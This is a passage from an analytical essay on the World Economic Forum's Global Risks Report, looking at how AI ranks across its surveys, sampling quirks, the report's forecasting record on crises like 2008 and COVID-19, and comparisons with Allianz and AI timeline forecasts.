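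The use of this paper shows that an argument from AI safety research has reached a mainstream report for business and political leaders. Still, the Forum is more concerned with jobs and military uses, which get far more space than the two short paragraphs on loss of control. In the second of those, the Forum warns that companies might stop understanding their own systems if AI agents do more of the research. AI's fifth place in the ten-year ranking does not show that respondents fear disempowerment, since many may have been thinking about unemployment or weapons.

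### What business leaders say about their own countries

The Forum's Executive Opinion Survey of business leaders produced different short-term results. For the 2026 report, the Forum ran the survey in 116 economies between March and June 2025. Executives chose from a list of 34 risks the five "most likely to pose the biggest threat" to their own country over the next two years, and the Forum ranked the risks in each economy by how many executives had selected them.

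AI was among the top five in 20 economies:

| Rank of AI | Economies |
|---|---|
| 1st | Germany, Kuwait, Viet Nam |
| 2nd | Ghana, Saudi Arabia |
| 3rd | Indonesia, North Macedonia, Oman, Rwanda, United Arab Emirates |
| 4th | Georgia, Malaysia, Philippines, Thailand, United States |
| 5th | Belgium, Kenya, Kosovo, Romania, South Korea |

AI made the top five risks in five of the eight South-East Asian economies in the survey and in four of the six Gulf states. It did not make the top five anywhere in Latin America, where executives were more likely to choose crime, unemployment and poor public services. It was also outside the top five in France, Japan, India and the United Kingdom. Wealth alone does not explain the pattern, since AI made the top five in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda but not in most of western Europe.

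These results don't necessarily contradict AI's 30th place in the Perception Survey, which also covers two years, because the two surveys asked different questions. Executives picked the risks "most likely to pose the biggest threat" to their own country, which combines likelihood with severity, while respondents to the Perception Survey rated severity for the whole world. Executives may also notice effects on their own industry that seem minor on a global scale. AI was outside the top five in 96 of the 116 economies, so most of the national results don't conflict with a low global rank.

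The survey averaged about 95 respondents per economy, so a few votes could move a risk several places in a country's ranking. The number of economies also changes, from 113 for the 2024 report to 121 for 2025 and 116 for 2026. The number of countries with AI in the top five is therefore a rough measure of any trend.

The Forum also finds its respondents differently in different countries. In most economies, its partner is a local university, research institute or business association. In 12 others, including Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom, the Forum lists Dynata, a company that runs online survey panels. AI was in the top five in 5 of those 12 economies (42%), compared with 15 of the other 104 (14%). If the 20 economies with AI in the top five were spread at random, a group of 12 would include five or more of them about 3% of the time.

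This doesn't show that online panels cause higher rankings for AI. The Dynata economies are mostly large and rich, and their executives may have more experience with AI. Checking enough features of the data will also turn up a few patterns this strong by chance. AI was outside the top five in seven of the Dynata economies, and two of the three countries that ranked it first, Kuwait and Viet Nam, had local partners. But the difference is large enough that Germany's first place and Kuwait's may not be fully comparable.

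## Use, track record and criticism

### Who uses the rankings

The report's first audience is the people attending the Davos meeting. When the 2008 edition came out, the reinsurer Swiss Re, a partner in the project, announced that the report's topics would be "at the core of the agenda" there (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2008). Insurers still promote the findings, and Marsh and Zurich announced the 2026 results (Carrier Management, 2026).

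Company risk officers both read the reports and contribute to them. The World Economic Forum thanks chief risk officers from firms such as Danske Bank in the acknowledgements to the 2026 report. Altiorem's *World Economic Forum's global risks report series*, an entry in an online library for finance professionals, recommends the reports for spotting large-scale threats and guiding long-term investment. A risk manager who copies the ranking into a company's risk register is therefore partly copying the views of other risk managers. The ranking also covers the whole world, so it is a poor guide to one company's exposure.

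Public bodies also circulate the report. The European Commission hosts a copy of the 2026 edition on its development cooperation site, and the UN refugee agency keeps the 2020 edition on its data portal, but this is weak evidence that the report influences policy.

Citations of the rankings vary in accuracy. The policy institute IISD (2025) correctly reported that misinformation was the top risk "over the next two years" in a survey of perceptions. Gruppo TIM's *WEF* (2026), a summary by the Italian telecoms company, correctly places disinformation among the most critical long-term risks, though misinformation ranked higher over two years (second) than over ten (fourth). The risk consultant James Kline wrote that the 2025 results reflected the views of over 11,000 business leaders in 121 countries, but those figures come from the Executive Opinion Survey and make the group behind the global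 ranking look about 12 times larger than it was.

Not everyone who cites the ranking is arguing for AI regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, cited it as an example of the fears they questioned in their study of election deepfakes.

### The record on past crises

The Forum's best example of anticipating a crisis is the financial crisis of 2008. Its 2007 report ranked a collapse in asset prices among the top five risks by both likelihood and impact, half a year before defaults on US subprime mortgages accelerated, according to the World Economic Forum's *How have global risks evolved?* (2015). The next report, in January 2008, warned that the credit squeeze could cause a US recession within 12 months, according to PreventionWeb's *Global risks 2008* (2008). But Swiss Re's announcement that month acknowledged that the scale and nature of the crisis had raised "fundamental questions".

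Catherine Bolgar, who wrote the 2015 article for Zurich, listed other successes, including the oil price spike of 2008, the floods of 2011 and the growth of cyberattacks. Counting these as successes is generous, because the Forum printed two top-five lists a year from 2007 to 2014, for a total of 80 places, and Bolgar acknowledged that floods happen somewhere every year. She also noted that a sharp slowdown in China was a top risk from 2007 to 2010, but growth did not drop below 6% as feared.

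The record on pandemics is worse. Pandemics were in the top five risks by impact in 2007 and 2008. Infectious disease returned to the top five only once in the following decade, in 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic, according to the World Economic Forum's *COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* (2020). *The Global Risks Report 2020* (World Economic Forum, 2020) ranked infectious disease 10th of 30 risks by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood.

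According to *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* (Knutson, 2020), that report came out on 15 January 2020, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan, and did not mention COVID-19. Nobody had identified the virus when respondents answered in autumn 2019, so their rating of infectious disease in general is a fairer test. They judged that infectious disease would do serious damage but was not among the most likely crises of the decade. One pandemic can't prove that judgement wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but anyone who set priorities by the likelihood list would have put pandemics low.

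A year later, infectious disease ranked first by impact, according to GARP (2021), an association of risk professionals. By the 2024 report it had fallen to 23rd of 34 risks on the two-year horizon and 19th on the ten-year horizon. Iannuzzi Zubler (2024), in *How misperceptions of risk could undermine global risk resilience*, argued that the underlying risk of an epidemic had stayed roughly flat throughout. She works for Zurich, one of the report's longstanding partners. Part of the fall may come from changes in method, because the World Economic Forum said it had "extensively reformed" the survey for the 2022 report. But a change of question is unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

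Respondents were slow to rank armed conflict as a leading short-term risk. As Lawrence and Homer-Dixon (2024) pointed out in *Are we doing any better?*, it entered the two-year top ten only in the 2024 report, although the Forum had collected answers for the 2023 report several months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Interstate conflict ranked fifth in the 2024 report, third in the next and fifth in the one after. In the 2025 report, the Forum admitted that conflict had been "overlooked as a leading two-year risk" two years earlier.

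The survey's record looks better in the 2015 report, which ranked interstate conflict as the most likely risk over the next ten years. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven years later. But Russia had annexed Crimea a few months before the survey, so respondents may have been reacting to the news.

### The Forum's own look back

Section 2.6 of the 2025 report reviews 20 years of survey results. Its main chart plots each risk's average ten-year rank against the standard deviation of that rank. This shows how highly respondents ranked each risk and how steady the ranking was, but not whether they were right. Extreme weather, for example, has been in the top six since 2014, while biodiversity loss rose from 37th in 2009 to 2nd in 2025.

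The World Economic Forum compares some ranks with events. It suggests that conflict rose from 24th to 7th between 2010 and 2011 partly because the Syrian civil war began in March 2011. But the 2011 report came out that January, so the war cannot have affected its ranks.

The retrospective's most useful finding for AI is that opinion on long-term technological risks has been among the most volatile. The 2006 technology list included nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields and "pervasive computing", none of which has its own item today. The Forum takes this volatility to mean that technology is the area to watch for surprises, but it could equally mean that respondents are poor at predicting which technologies will cause trouble.

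### What would count as success

The World Economic Forum usually responds to criticism of its record by saying that it isn't forecasting. In the 2026 report, it writes that the report "does not offer predictions" but presents possible futures so that leaders can prevent or manage them. This is reasonable, since a warning that leads people to prevent a crisis will look like a false alarm afterwards. However, the Forum has also claimed successes. In its retrospective, it describes earlier concern about conflict as "validated" by the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan. By the same standard, later events can also count against the rankings.

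The survey's rankings could be judged in at least three ways. If they are forecasts, the risks that respondents rated likely should have happened more often than the others. If they are warnings, leaders should have prepared better because of them, and showing this would require evidence about leaders' decisions. If they only record opinion, they should represent the people the Forum wants to describe, which is hard to check because the sample is not random.

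Researchers have tested the rankings mainly as forecasts. The preprint *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* compares the likelihoods in the reports with historical shocks and finds "consistent misalignment across most risk categories". It covers reports from 2006 to 2024, but the Forum stopped asking for likelihood ratings after the 2021 report, so this finding applies mostly to the old method. The preprint also concludes that the reports' text, compared with the survey answers, gives too much weight to economics and too little to environmental and social problems.

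Szymanski, Lin and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013). They took the likelihood ratings of the 50 risks in the 2013 report, then searched news and academic articles to decide whether each risk was active in each of the 156 months from 2000 to 2012. This gave them 7,800 data points.

In their model, an inactive risk can start by itself or be set off by active risks linked to it. The chance that it starts in a given month is

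1 − e^−(s + c),

where s is the risk's own rate and c is the sum of the rates at which its active neighbours trigger it. If s were 0.02 and c were 0.01, the chance would be about 3%. The survey ratings determined how the risks differed from one another, and the researchers tuned the overall rates to match history. A model with links between risks matched the record better than one without them.

This suggests that respondents' views of how risks connect contain real information. But respondents answered in autumn 2012, when they already knew what had happened since 2000. The study therefore shows that their answers fit past events, but leaves open whether such answers could have predicted those events.

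### Whether respondents know enough about AI

Respondents rate AI regardless of how much they know about it, so a banker's or public health specialist's score counts as much as a computer scientist's.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took a different approach, surveying 272 specialists with the Delphi method, which lets experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. Screening questions checked for evidence of expertise, such as peer-reviewed publications or policy documents. The study divided AI risk into 24 areas, and participants rated only the areas they knew, except when rating overall concern. They also estimated the probability of different levels of harm over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumed practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In the two recruitment channels for which the researchers could give a response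 rate, 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) finished the survey.

People who choose to study AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts, and knowing about AI doesn't qualify anyone to compare its risks with those of water shortages. Ranking such different risks requires generalists. There is also a case for surveying leaders regardless of their expertise. In its own survey of 28 global risks, the United Nations argues that perceptions "determine support for policy responses".

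These replies are valid if the survey is a poll of influential people, but they don't support the World Economic Forum's description of all its respondents as "experts", at least on AI. The Forum already records each respondent's area of expertise, so it could publish technology specialists' AI scores alongside everyone else's.

The Forum could also bring back the margins of error it printed in the 2013 report, which were 1–2% of the average scores, according to Szymanski and colleagues.

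### Severity without likelihood

An organisation deciding where to spend money usually needs to know both how bad a risk would be and how likely it is. A 15% chance of losing $500 billion is an expected loss of $75 billion, while a 0.5% chance of losing $2 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion. A ranking by severity alone would put the second risk first. Readers of the World Economic Forum's 2009 report could estimate expected losses from its bands for probability and loss, but they can't do so from a severity score.

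The best defence of asking about severity but not probability is that few people can give a meaningful probability for something as vague as "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", and a falsely precise number might mislead more than no number. Severity is also useful for deciding which disasters need a plan even if they are unlikely.

That defence assumes that respondents keep likelihood out of their scores, and the results suggest they don't. In the 2020 report, when respondents rated likelihood separately, weapons of mass destruction ranked second by impact. In the 2024 report, a similar item on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons ranked 31st of 34 for severity over two years. Respondents probably gave it low scores because they did not expect a nuclear attack by 2026, rather than because they had come to think one would do less harm.

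The gap between the two-year and ten-year scores fits this explanation. In the 2026 report, even natural disasters unrelated to weather, such as earthquakes, scored higher over ten years. An earthquake in 2034 would not be much worse than one in 2027, but one is more likely to happen within ten years than within two. The questionnaire's wording, "likely impact (severity)", encourages respondents to mix likelihood with severity.

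The severity score therefore probably mixes severity and likelihood, in proportions that vary by respondent. A mix may be closer to what planners need than pure severity, but nobody can separate the two. This matters especially for AI, whose low two-year score could mean that respondents expect little harm even if something goes wrong, or that they expect serious harm but not yet.

### A list that keeps changing

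Around 20 of the 50 risks on the 2013 list had disappeared or merged into others by 2017, according to *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (2017). One item on unmanageable inflation or deflation was split into two. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018) reports that illicit trade moved from the geopolitical category to the economic one, which changes the balance between categories even if respondents' opinions stay the same.

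These changes can be mistaken for changes of opinion. According to the Forum's retrospective, critical change to Earth systems rose from 21st in 2013 to 4th in 2014. The list shrank from 50 risks to about 30 in the same year, so this risk was ranked against far fewer others.

The same problem affects a recent claim about technology. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) describes technological risks as "on the rise" because they held two places in the 2022 report's top-ten lists and five in the 2026 report's, counting both time horizons. But misinformation and AI account for three of those five places, and neither had its own item in 2022.

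The Forum warned in its 2020 report that risks "may not be strictly comparable across years", and it says it now keeps the concept behind each item "broadly consistent". Some change is necessary, since a list frozen in 2006 would still include electromagnetic fields and have no item for AI. When the Forum changes an item, it could give the old version to half the sample and the new version to the other half for one year. Readers could then see how much of a jump came from the wording.

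### Following the news

The Forum's president, Børge Brende, made this criticism in March 2020, as StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* reported. Brende wrote that people feel most threatened by "what feels closest", and cited the high rank of infectious disease after Ebola and the rise of climate concerns from 2016, which was then the warmest year on record. More recent rankings follow the same pattern. The cost of living came first in the 2023 report, after a surge in inflation, and geoeconomic confrontation came first in the 2026 report, after a year of tariff disputes.

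It is sensible for respondents to react to news when the danger itself has changed. A trade war makes further trade restrictions more likely, so they were right to take tariffs more seriously in 2025. By this standard, the rise of geoeconomic confrontation in the rankings seems reasonable, but the swings in the ranking of infectious disease look like a mistake.

The long-term rankings have a related weakness. Lawrence and Homer-Dixon noted that the 2024 report's ten-year top ten left out war, even though nearly two-thirds of respondents expected upheaval or catastrophe within ten years. The 2025 and 2026 lists left it out too. Respondents seem to treat war as a present danger that will pass, even though they expect the world to become more turbulent.

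AI is a partial exception. It was in the news constantly between autumn 2023 and autumn 2025, yet its severity ranks barely moved. Either the coverage did not sway respondents or they had already decided that AI was a problem for later.

### Other surveys and forecasts

The insurer Allianz (2026) published its Risk Barometer on the same day as the 2026 report. Allianz had asked 3,338 risk management experts in 97 countries and territories about the main concerns for companies in the year ahead. AI rose from tenth place to second, chosen by 32% of respondents, behind cyber incidents at 42%.

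Allianz asked about harm to companies, which partly explains why its result differs from AI's 30th place in the Forum's two-year ranking. The Forum's closest equivalent is its question about current risks, in which AI ranked eighth.

Allianz can also compare its survey with claims records. Its *AI Risk*, published in July 2026, reported that confirmed losses related to AI remained limited and that AI would not rank among the biggest causes of loss based on claims alone. This doesn't show that the risk managers were wrong, because claims record past losses and many kinds of harm from AI would never lead to a claim. The Forum offers no similar comparison between its rankings and actual losses.

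Other organisations rank risks differently because they ask different people. Among the reports that the World Academy of Art and Science compared, the Eurasia Group, a consultancy that relies on its own analysts, put a "US political revolution" first for 2026. The Global Challenges Foundation put climate change first.

Forecasts of AI progress commit forecasters to more than a severity score does, because they give dates that can turn out to be wrong. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. These are different milestones, so the 13-year gap exaggerates the disagreement.

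The survey for the 2026 report closed in September 2025, more than a year before either forecast. The first forecast date falls within the survey's two-year window, for which respondents ranked AI 30th, and the second falls beyond its ten-year window. Both forecasts are about AI replacing researchers rather than causing harm. AI could replace researchers without causing a disaster, or cause one well before it replaces them.
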